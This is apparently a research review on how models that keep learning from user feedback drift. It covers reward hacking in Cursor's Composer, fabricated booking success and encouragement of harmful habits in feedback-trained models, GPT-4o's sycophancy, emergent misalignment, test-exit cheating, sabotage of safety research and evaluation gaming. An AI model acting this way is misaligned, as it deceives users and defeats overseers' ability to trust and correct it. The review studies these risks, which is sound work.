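Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer improved its score without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never got a negative reward.

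It may seem odd that training could strengthen a behaviour that it ignored. Suppose that Composer succeeds at some hard kind of task 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. Probabilities have to add up to one, so broken calls become more likely even though nothing rewards them. If they start at 1% and each cycle cuts the odds of a real attempt against a broken call by a tenth, broken calls make up half of the responses after 44 cycles. At five hours a cycle, that takes about nine days. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism only needs failure to cost more than a discarded example.)

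Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company found the problem.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix, because Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, so it shouldn't be punished for every question. A quirk in the reward also meant that asking too many questions never became worse than editing. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

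The two cases have the same structure as Tab's reward, in which doing nothing earns zero. Cursor designed Tab's reward that way because no suggestion is better for a programmer than a bad one. But Composer learned two ways to do nothing that Cursor hadn't planned for, on tasks where the user needed an attempt.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, since any step from data collection to scoring could have a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw to fix.

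This is right about hacks that annoy people, if the company records the annoyance. But Jackson and colleagues' examples don't support it very well. The needless questions showed up in a graph of editing rates, and a user who got one may simply have answered it. Jackson and colleagues also say a higher reward means a better model *if* the reward captures what users want, and both hacks happened because the reward didn't capture that.

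### Turning replies into training data

Most people who use an assistant never press a rating button, but nearly everyone replies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that trains an agent on those replies while people continue to use it. They tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Suppose that the assistant edits the wrong file and the user writes, "You should have checked the file first." The system gets two training signals from this:

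- A judge model reads the assistant's output and the user's reply, and scores the output 1, −1 or 0. A request for a correction counts as −1, and moving on to the next task counts as 1.
- If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge rewrites it as a hint of one to three sentences. Training then uses the hint as self-distillation uses an expert's demonstration, with a copy of the assistant that can see the hint acting as the teacher.

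A hint can indicate which words to change in an answer that a score would only mark as bad. But many replies contain no useful correction, so Wang and colleagues use both hints and scores.

Poor hints can make training unstable, so the system generates three and uses the one for which the teacher's likely tokens best match the assistant's. It also limits how much any single token can affect an update.

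The judge is instructed to treat every change request as a sign that the output failed, but it doesn't get the user's original request. So if a user asks for a meeting on Monday and then writes, "Change it to Tuesday", the assistant may get −1 for doing what it was told.

#### Three simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three users, all simulated by a language model. A student did maths homework with the assistant, a teaching assistant graded it, and a teacher wrote comments on the result. The student disliked bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. The teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens of feedback, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first response satisfied the user three times in a row without a reminder.

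| Method | One model learning from all three users | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (text memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (text memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Using both signals was clearly better than using either alone. Wang and colleagues' method learned faster than text memory only when one model learned from all three users, although they conclude that it is faster without stating that condition. When a model learned from one user at a time, the two methods' averages were almost identical, and Mem0 satisfied the student after 13.4 sessions, compared with 19.2 for weight training. They guess that shared training helped because the three goals are linked within the model. A user whose wishes conflicted with the others', such as one who wanted very short answers, might have gained less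 from shared training.

The results measure how quickly the assistant changed its style, but not whether its maths and grading stayed correct. In one example, the comment on a student's work before training was just "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, the assistant wrote several paragraphs with emoji, calling the work brilliant and praising the student for not dividing by four. This meets the teacher's request for warmth, but it's doubtful that the student learns more from it.

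#### Homework without signs of AI

Wang and colleagues describe the simulated student as trying to avoid appearing to rely on AI, which is why *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the experiment as an example of a poor incentive. But the instructions they print for the student forbid it from asking the assistant to hide its help, and tell it to ask for a clear explanation that it can learn from.

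This mismatch weakens the experiment as evidence that the assistant learned to help people cheat. But a student who wants to understand the method and one who wants to fool a teacher could both ask for plain, casual prose and be satisfied when they got it. If the judge rewards the assistant for satisfying the student, helping a student cheat can earn the same reward as helping one learn. The teacher, who would object to the cheating, isn't part of the conversation.

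Wang and colleagues also warn that, in real use, misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model, and a model trained on one person's sessions may store private information. Their system trains after every 16 examples, so a single hostile user could supply all the examples for an update. Cursor's much larger batches would dilute one person's feedback, but not a bias that most users share.

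### When approval is the goal

Researchers were worried about training on user approval before Cursor did it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds of simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip.

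In another setting, users asked a chatbot for advice as they would a therapist. Some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and gave good ratings when they got it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. This policy maximises reward because the bad advice doesn't lower ratings from the other 98%.

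It also makes the problem hard to find. A random check of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed general safety data into every round of training, which is a simple version of the proposal to continue character training during deployment. This didn't help much with the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training data. That is some evidence against relying on a fixed share of good examples, but the safety data came from existing public collections and had little to do with the situations where the model misbehaved. Examples written about vulnerable users might have worked better.

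A second language model then filtered harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the first model from lying about the ticket. Instead, it learned to discourage the user from booking, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York, and the filter was less likely to catch this.

The experiments used small, older models and simulated users that the researchers designed to be exploitable. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted deception, but not how often real users' ratings would reward it.

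#### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe an experiment using real ratings from Meta's chatbot, where users can add a heart to a message. They trained a model to predict which responses would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the helpfulness and safety weights at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

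In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with a middle weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with no weight, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. To get the extra 280, Meta changed the chatbot's tone for everyone, including the great majority who never reacted.

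Most visibly, the chatbot became more positive and bubbly. When training put too much weight on getting hearts from users, the chatbot began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often add a heart as they close a conversation, so the model had probably learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. This happened despite a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

The heart predictor also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely like being refused. Han and colleagues tried removing such cases from its training data, with little effect, and relied on the separate safety reward to address the problem. In their summary, they say that the trained models maintained helpfulness and safety, but their results show that both scores fell, and that helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. They also describe this as a trade-off, which is more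 accurate.

#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The case is useful because the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards, although this was a single release of a model with fixed weights and not continual learning.

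OpenAI believes the ratings contributed to the flattery, since users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The company's early assessment was that several changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

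OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't catch the failure. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in a small A/B test liked it.

The A/B test wasn't much of an independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used in training. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test. Live training can have the same problem. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop that Cursor used for Tab, in which the model is trained on whether people accept its suggestions and is deployed if the acceptance rate rises. Measuring the acceptance rate is a reasonable way to find out whether training worked, but it can't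 reveal that acceptance was the wrong target.

### What users can't tell the developer

A user's reaction can only reflect what the user knows. The customer with the fake booking was satisfied because the error message was hidden, and ratings from a million more customers in the same position wouldn't help. Coding assistants have the same problem when nobody reads the code. Cursor's measure of whether an edit persists is better than a quick thumbs-up, but bad code can persist for years if it seems to work.

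Feedback can also arrive before an edit's flaws are known. In March 2026, Composer typically got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a security hole in that edit came to light three months later, Cursor would have run more than 400 training cycles by then, and the original reaction would have counted in the edit's favour.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later find tiresome. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, can be much harder to predict from individual responses. They chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds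 of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and users who come back aren't necessarily better off, since people who have become dependent on a chatbot for emotional support will also come back.

Finally, user feedback leaves out people who are affected by the assistant but never use it. If a coding agent helps a company mislead its customers, the company may give it good feedback. Developers can handle such cases with rules and separate safety rewards, as Meta tried to do, but then those measures keep the model honest, rather than user feedback.

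### Fast correction against fast exploitation

Live training speeds up both a developer's fixes and the model's discovery of loopholes. The GPT-4o episode gives a rough idea of how long each part of a correction takes. OpenAI started releasing the update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The flattering model was therefore in use for up to five days, and spotting the problem took at least as long as undoing it. Cursor could have completed about 24 training cycles in those five days.

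The faster approach may well be safer for measurable failures. In the earlier example, broken tool calls took 44 cycles to reach half of the responses on hard tasks, but they passed 5% after 16. A developer tracking them could have stepped in after three or four days, before most of the damage. With a conventional release, the same behaviour could develop fully during training and reach every user at once. Early detection only works if the developer is measuring the right thing, as Cursor was with editing rates.

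Short update cycles don't help correct a failure that users react well to. If a model learns to hide its errors, each cycle strengthens the habit and satisfaction scores improve, so the developer would see no sign of a problem in the feedback. The habit might start very small, but shorter cycles would make it grow faster.

Repeated fixes can also favour hacks that monitoring misses. In one simulated case, Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings, and the model switched to a subtler way of avoiding a bad rating. Some fixes do remove the incentive to hack, and counting broken tool calls as failures seems to be one of them. Cursor found and fixed two hacks, but the number it missed is unknown.

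To estimate that, a developer could exclude a random sample of live sessions from training. Reviewers would examine the complete record of each session, including tool calls that the user never saw, and check the results again some weeks later. If reviewers rated the sessions with the highest rewards best, and this stayed true as training went on, the case for live feedback would be much stronger. If rewards and ratings diverged, the developer would know that the model was learning to please users at the expense of the work. Jackson and colleagues report no comparison of this kind.

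Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, working in the background for hours before anyone checks on them. They think feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because the user can assess a finished result. That is probably true for a program that either runs or doesn't. But the user will have watched less of the work, so a good reaction will be weaker evidence of how the agent did it.

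## How training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere

Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions occurred in the task it was being trained on. Training on one task can also change how a model responds to unrelated requests, because it uses the same weights for every request. For example, an update that teaches CodeBot to write shorter code reviews also changes, at least slightly, the weights that determine whether it will help someone write malware.

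For a small update, calculus gives the approximate size of this side effect. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss on the new task, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. Let $g_B$ be the same for a behaviour that the developer wants to keep. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, so the loss on the old behaviour changes by about

$$\Delta \ell_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

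If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is near zero and the old behaviour survives, but if they partly oppose each other, every step on the new task damages the old behaviour. Suppose CodeBot refuses a malware request 95% of the time, and each training step on code reviews raises the loss on that refusal by 0.03. After 50 steps the loss has risen by 1.5 and CodeBot refuses only about 21% of the time, although no training example mentioned malware. In a real network the side effect would change from step to step, so it would have to be measured.

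### Harmless training and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it more likely to give harmful answers. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) traces this finding to Qi and colleagues in 2023 and reports the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral models trained on school maths problems, film reviews or code. Its setting is a company that lets customers upload data to customise a model, so the company controls the training method but not the examples. The developer of a model that learns during deployment would be in much the same position.

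They treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. Standard remedies for forgetting reduced the damage. This fits their explanation but is only weak evidence for it, since replaying old refusals would probably help whatever the cause.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the training examples that make a model less safe. They trained two newer chat models on 3,000 examples at a time from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. Each run used random examples, those with the largest gradients (the ones that would change the weights most), or those with middling gradients. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, then each trained model's KL divergence from the pretrained model and from the chat model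 before this training.

| Model | Training examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | From pretrained model | From starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 2.1% | | |
| | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3.2% | | |
| | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
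| | Middling gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on random examples raised the share of harmful requests Qwen helped with from about one in 48 to one in eight. That is a serious decline in safety for a product with millions of users, though the model still refused most harmful requests.

The examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer questions, where the chat model would have written a paragraph but the target was a word or two. In the experiments on fast weight updates, training on bare answers also damaged arithmetic and medical reasoning. Refusals are fairly wordy, so training a model to be terse might weaken them too, but this is a guess.

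### Springing back towards pretrained behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes a more general explanation, which it calls elasticity. On this account, pretrained models tend to keep their original distribution when developers try to align them, and aligned models return to it faster the more deeply they were aligned. The evidence for this rebound involves reverse fine-tuning, which deliberately trains the model in the opposite direction, so it doesn't directly test the effect of harmless training.

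Bach and colleagues write the theory as a force that each past dataset exerts on the model:

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}|\cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{D}})$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the dataset, and the other term is the change in the model's divergence from that dataset's distribution. If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the safety data, it pulls a thousand times harder for the same change in divergence. One problem with the analogy is that the pretraining text isn't present during fine-tuning. Each update depends only on the new examples and the current weights, so any pull would have to come from how pretraining shaped those weights.

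The divergences in the table are the best test of the idea among these results, but they support it only modestly. In both models, training on large-gradient examples left the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its starting point than training on the other examples did. But for Qwen, the gap between large-gradient and random examples is 0.01. The comparison also omits how far the chat models were from their pretrained versions before this training, so we can't tell whether any of them moved back. Llama trained on the worst examples was still much closer to its starting point (0.14) than to the pretrained model (0.51), although nearly five times as many harmful requests succeeded. Evidently, refusals can weaken a lot while most of the model's behaviour changes little.

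Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the chat model back towards the pretrained one. They found a weak tendency in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

If elasticity turned out to be strong, that would weaken Byrnes's dilution argument, because harmless updates would pull a model back towards human text. But it wouldn't reduce the concern about malware, since a pretrained model that continues any text will also continue a request for malicious code.

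### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Besides weakening a model's refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully when nobody has made a harmful request. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this effect and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the holes. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several researchers with the original. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions looked like coding tasks.

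Two control datasets help identify the cause. Models trained on secure code for the same requests didn't become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. The other control used exactly the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on that dataset didn't become broadly misaligned either. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what the exchange implies about whoever wrote the answer. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies one for a class.

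Later work found that the second control could also produce misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data, then asked it ordinary questions in a similar classroom framing. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the model trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

#### Looking inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, after training on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

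"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compares GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers tested the 1,000 whose activity had increased most by turning each one up or down. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

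The researchers selected these features because they had this effect, so the effect alone proves little. But the strongest feature was clearly connected to villains in human text, and several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. These connections are good evidence for the persona account, in which training selects a character the model already learned in pretraining. However, no single feature matched the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The insecure-code models talked more about wanting control, for example, while the bad-advice models were more likely to harm the user with their answers.

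Reinforcement learning had the same effect. When the OpenAI researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a new persona, such as a "bad boy". The reward was a number and contained no malicious text to copy, so the persona must have come from the model itself.

#### How well the damage reverses

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. In the OpenAI experiments, training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though it had nothing to do with code. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the broad misalignment was easier to remove than the insecure coding that had led to it.

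To test how thoroughly further training can repair misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers nearly vanished on standard questions, but asking for answers in the form of a Python string raised the rate to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that request. The researchers rightly present this as misalignment that a trigger can still bring out, but one misaligned answer in about 240 is also a large improvement.

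The results from mixing good and bad data are more worrying. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the same questions under the coding prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from somebody bored on a fishing trip and to none from somebody bored on a road trip.

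A model that learns during deployment would usually train on a mixture of good and bad data. Most of what CodeBot learns from its users would be fine and a little would be bad, with no final stretch of clean training unless the developer added one. The bad part could then affect CodeBot's behaviour only in situations similar to those where it was learned, such as conversations about fishing, which a tester might not think to try.

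### Reward hacking that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that emergent misalignment can arise from ordinary reinforcement learning as well as from training on deliberately sabotaged code, which nobody would use for a product. They told a model about a few ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through invented documents in its training text. One method was to end the program before any test ran, with an exit code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training.

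After the model learned to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Yudelson and Ivanov describe this spread from cheating to other misconduct as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Dubiński and colleagues report that further safety training on chat-style requests eliminated the misconduct in chat, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model works as an agent.

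When the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has started using it in training Claude. The added sentence meant that a model that hacked was following instructions rather than violating them. The reward and the hacking were the same with and without that sentence, so reward for hacking can't be the whole cause of the wider misalignment.

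*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) confirmed this in an open experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would normally fail. After only 24 training steps, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly every time and had become more misaligned. Models with the inoculating prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never hacked.

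They also tried to inoculate the model by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model seemed convinced, as it defended the idea in debates and approved of its own hacks. But after reward training it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Documents worked when they created a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical stance, but not when they had to replace an existing one. This gives some support to Byrnes's point that a model can absorb a statement about good conduct without the link that makes the statement affect its behaviour.

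#### Trying it on customers

Inoculation prompting would be awkward for a model that learns from live use. In Anthropic's method, the prompt includes the same sentence when the model attempts the task and when it trains on the attempt. CodeBot's attempts are customers' sessions, so the developer would have to tell it, while it works on a customer's code, that gaming the tests is fine. The developer could instead insert the sentence after the session, before training on it. Anthropic tested an offline version of this, with supervised training on rewritten attempts, and it didn't prevent the misalignment from spreading.

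Dubiński and colleagues add that inoculation can leave a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong trivia answers under a prompt that asked for them. The same prompt later produced misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if the training data was on-policy, and 21.6% if it came from another model. They suggest that including written reasoning in the training data also helps. In a different model, misalignment fell from 18.4% to 3.1% with the reasoning included and to 6.3% when they removed it from the same data, so the reasoning itself accounts for only a small part of the drop.

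#### Attempts to repeat the result

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce Anthropic's findings with four open models of 7 to 120 billion weights. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them. Misconduct beyond the hacks was inconsistent. On a misalignment score averaged over six tests, the most misaligned models in this setting scored from 4% to 6.4%.

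One 7-billion-parameter model that learned about the hacks from invented documents scored 12.8%. About 85% of that came from a single test, in which the model can frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules so that the firm expands the AI's role. The model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, which is alarming, but a generally evil model should have done badly on more than one test. A comparison model trained without any opportunity to hack also became somewhat more misaligned.

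Golechha and colleagues got the opposite of the expected inoculation result, with the most misalignment on average under a prompt that encouraged hacking. In a comment exchange, they agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. They also found that a KL penalty led models to hack while writing out reasoning about solving the problem honestly. These models showed less misalignment on the tests, but their written reasoning reflected what they were doing less accurately.

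Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover ways to cheat for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and in one environment it replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. The cheating carried over to some new settings, including a chess game. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise reports that cheating learned in a small open testbed generalises to unseen domains. But on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, Yudelson and Ivanov's trained models scored about the same as before, close to zero.

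Yudelson and Ivanov also told the model during training that reward hacking was evil and forbidden. If cheating against instructions makes a model broadly misaligned, this training should have done so. The hack rate dipped and then recovered, and the model never mentioned the warning. Afterwards it cheated slightly more on one coding test, but its behaviour was otherwise unchanged. The same two models do become misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the invented documents in other experiments taught models to see reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a bad character. That's plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because some of the other experiments produced misalignment with hints in the prompt alone.

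In the OpenAI study, a model that had learned to hack real coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Agents that change themselves

In all these experiments, researchers chose data or tasks that could teach bad behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that were only trying to improve at ordinary work by updating their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

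To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that train on problems they generate themselves. Every model became less safe, and the two tracked over 200 steps declined gradually. After self-training, one 7-billion-weight model responded safely to 59.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, and a round of safety training raised this only to 62.75%. Shao and colleagues describe the decline as a loss of safety alignment. But several of these models, including that one, started from a pretrained version that hadn't been through a developer's later safety training. Their decline therefore can't have been a return to pretrained behaviour, and is a small, direct example of self-training moving a model away from it.

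Changing the memory had a larger effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and writing down strategies. With the same weights, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without these notes and 54.4% with them. The comparison was between notes and no notes, so some of the drop could come from having any long, task-focused text in the context. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

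Agents also learned shortcuts from memory. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent's record was stable for 50 rounds. It then gave an unreasonable customer a refund, received a high rating, and soon began offering refunds too readily. In 40 test cases across sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models with such memories often harmed the user or company by repeating what had earned good ratings before. Several did so more than 60% of the time, and none did so without the memories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) runs a similar test and attributes the behaviour to agents storing highly rated interactions and retrieving them for cases that look alike. Shao and colleagues emphasise that this kind of misbehaviour arises spontaneously, but they wrote the memories for the 40 cases by hand. The refund agent is better evidence that it arises spontaneously,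 though it's only one run.

The tool results show real security problems, but they are less relevant to drift because they mostly reflect behaviour that was already unsafe. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average (the paper's introduction says over 76%, which is the figure for the worst model). They also accepted nearly all of the malicious code that the researchers hid in popular software projects.

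An automatic optimiser changed a coding agent from making one attempt to making three and combining them, and refusals of malicious requests dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the system uses any attempt that isn't a refusal, it will refuse only when all three do, which is 4.8% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but the extra attempts could explain the drop even if the model's own behaviour hardly changed.

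### Which explanation fits

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the insecure-code experiment, is subtitled "How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs". Erosion describes well what harmless training does to refusals, but it doesn't explain emergent misalignment well. The OpenAI researchers got the same result from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had little safety alignment to erode. That version would answer nearly any request, but it didn't offer plans to rob banks unprompted until they trained it on bad advice. Losing refusals also shouldn't cause a model to express admiration for Nazis.

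The persona account explains those cases much better. It accounts for why identical code has different effects depending on who asked for it, why permission to cheat protects a model's character, and why a hundred or so good examples can reverse so much of the change. It explains some of the triggers less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also trigger the Hitler persona. The model had linked the persona partly to the words of the instruction, regardless of their meaning.

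A reward-seeking policy, the kind Byrnes expects, should misbehave wherever that could raise its score and have no particular reason to be malicious elsewhere. Yudelson and Ivanov's models come closest to this description. They cheated at chess and when told not to cheat, and otherwise behaved well. But they didn't pursue reward very hard. In one maze task, they could have found and exploited the file that calculated their score, but they usually didn't look for it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to seek reward, which seems right.

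The most dramatic changes in behaviour so far look like models taking on characters from human text, rather than reward replacing human text as the source of their behaviour. This supports the optimists more than Byrnes, but it also means that a small amount of the wrong data can bring out a bad character as quickly as good data can restore a decent one. It provides little evidence about Byrnes's sealed box, because Jose and Stastny's models trained for only 24 steps, and even the longer runs started from a model whose abilities came mostly from pretraining.

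A developer would need to know why a continually learning model's behaviour had changed, because each cause needs a different repair. Replaying old refusals should help a model that has forgotten them, and changing what the training implies about the model's motives should help one that has taken on a bad persona. If the model cheats because cheating is rewarded, neither would do much, and the developer would need a reward that can't be earned by cheating.

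## Keeping a changing model close to the one that was tested

A developer can repair a change in a model's behaviour only after somebody notices it. Tests before release cover one checkpoint, but users of a model that keeps learning get later ones.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot's refusals. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot declines to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals, for example by explaining that they are security professionals testing a client's network. Most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot's updates favour whatever satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in when someone objects, although nobody attacked it or intended this.

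The example would work even if many of those users were lying. A criminal who gets working malware is satisfied too, so CodeBot gets a good reaction from everyone it gives in to, and the feedback doesn't show which of them were legitimate.

The Initiative describes two other ways an evaluation can stop being valid. CodeBot could learn hacking techniques from honest conversations with security researchers, and an earlier finding that it had limited hacking skill would no longer hold. It could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than with ordinary users. A new test wouldn't help then, because it would measure only how CodeBot behaves when tested.

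Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, raises the same problem for model cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. She argues that current evaluations cost too much to repeat continually, and that a model given the same tests repeatedly might adapt to them. The developer can easily fix part of the second problem by testing a copy of the model with learning switched off. But the tests still influence what the model becomes if the developer uses the results to decide which checkpoints to keep.

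### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the tested checkpoint refuses 99% of malware requests and a later one refuses 97%. The number of harmful requests has tripled from one success in 100 to three, but a short test could easily miss the difference. To compare two refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

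prompts for each checkpoint. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its "power"), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. The calculation is then 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 prompts. Detecting a fall to 98.5% would take about 7,700.

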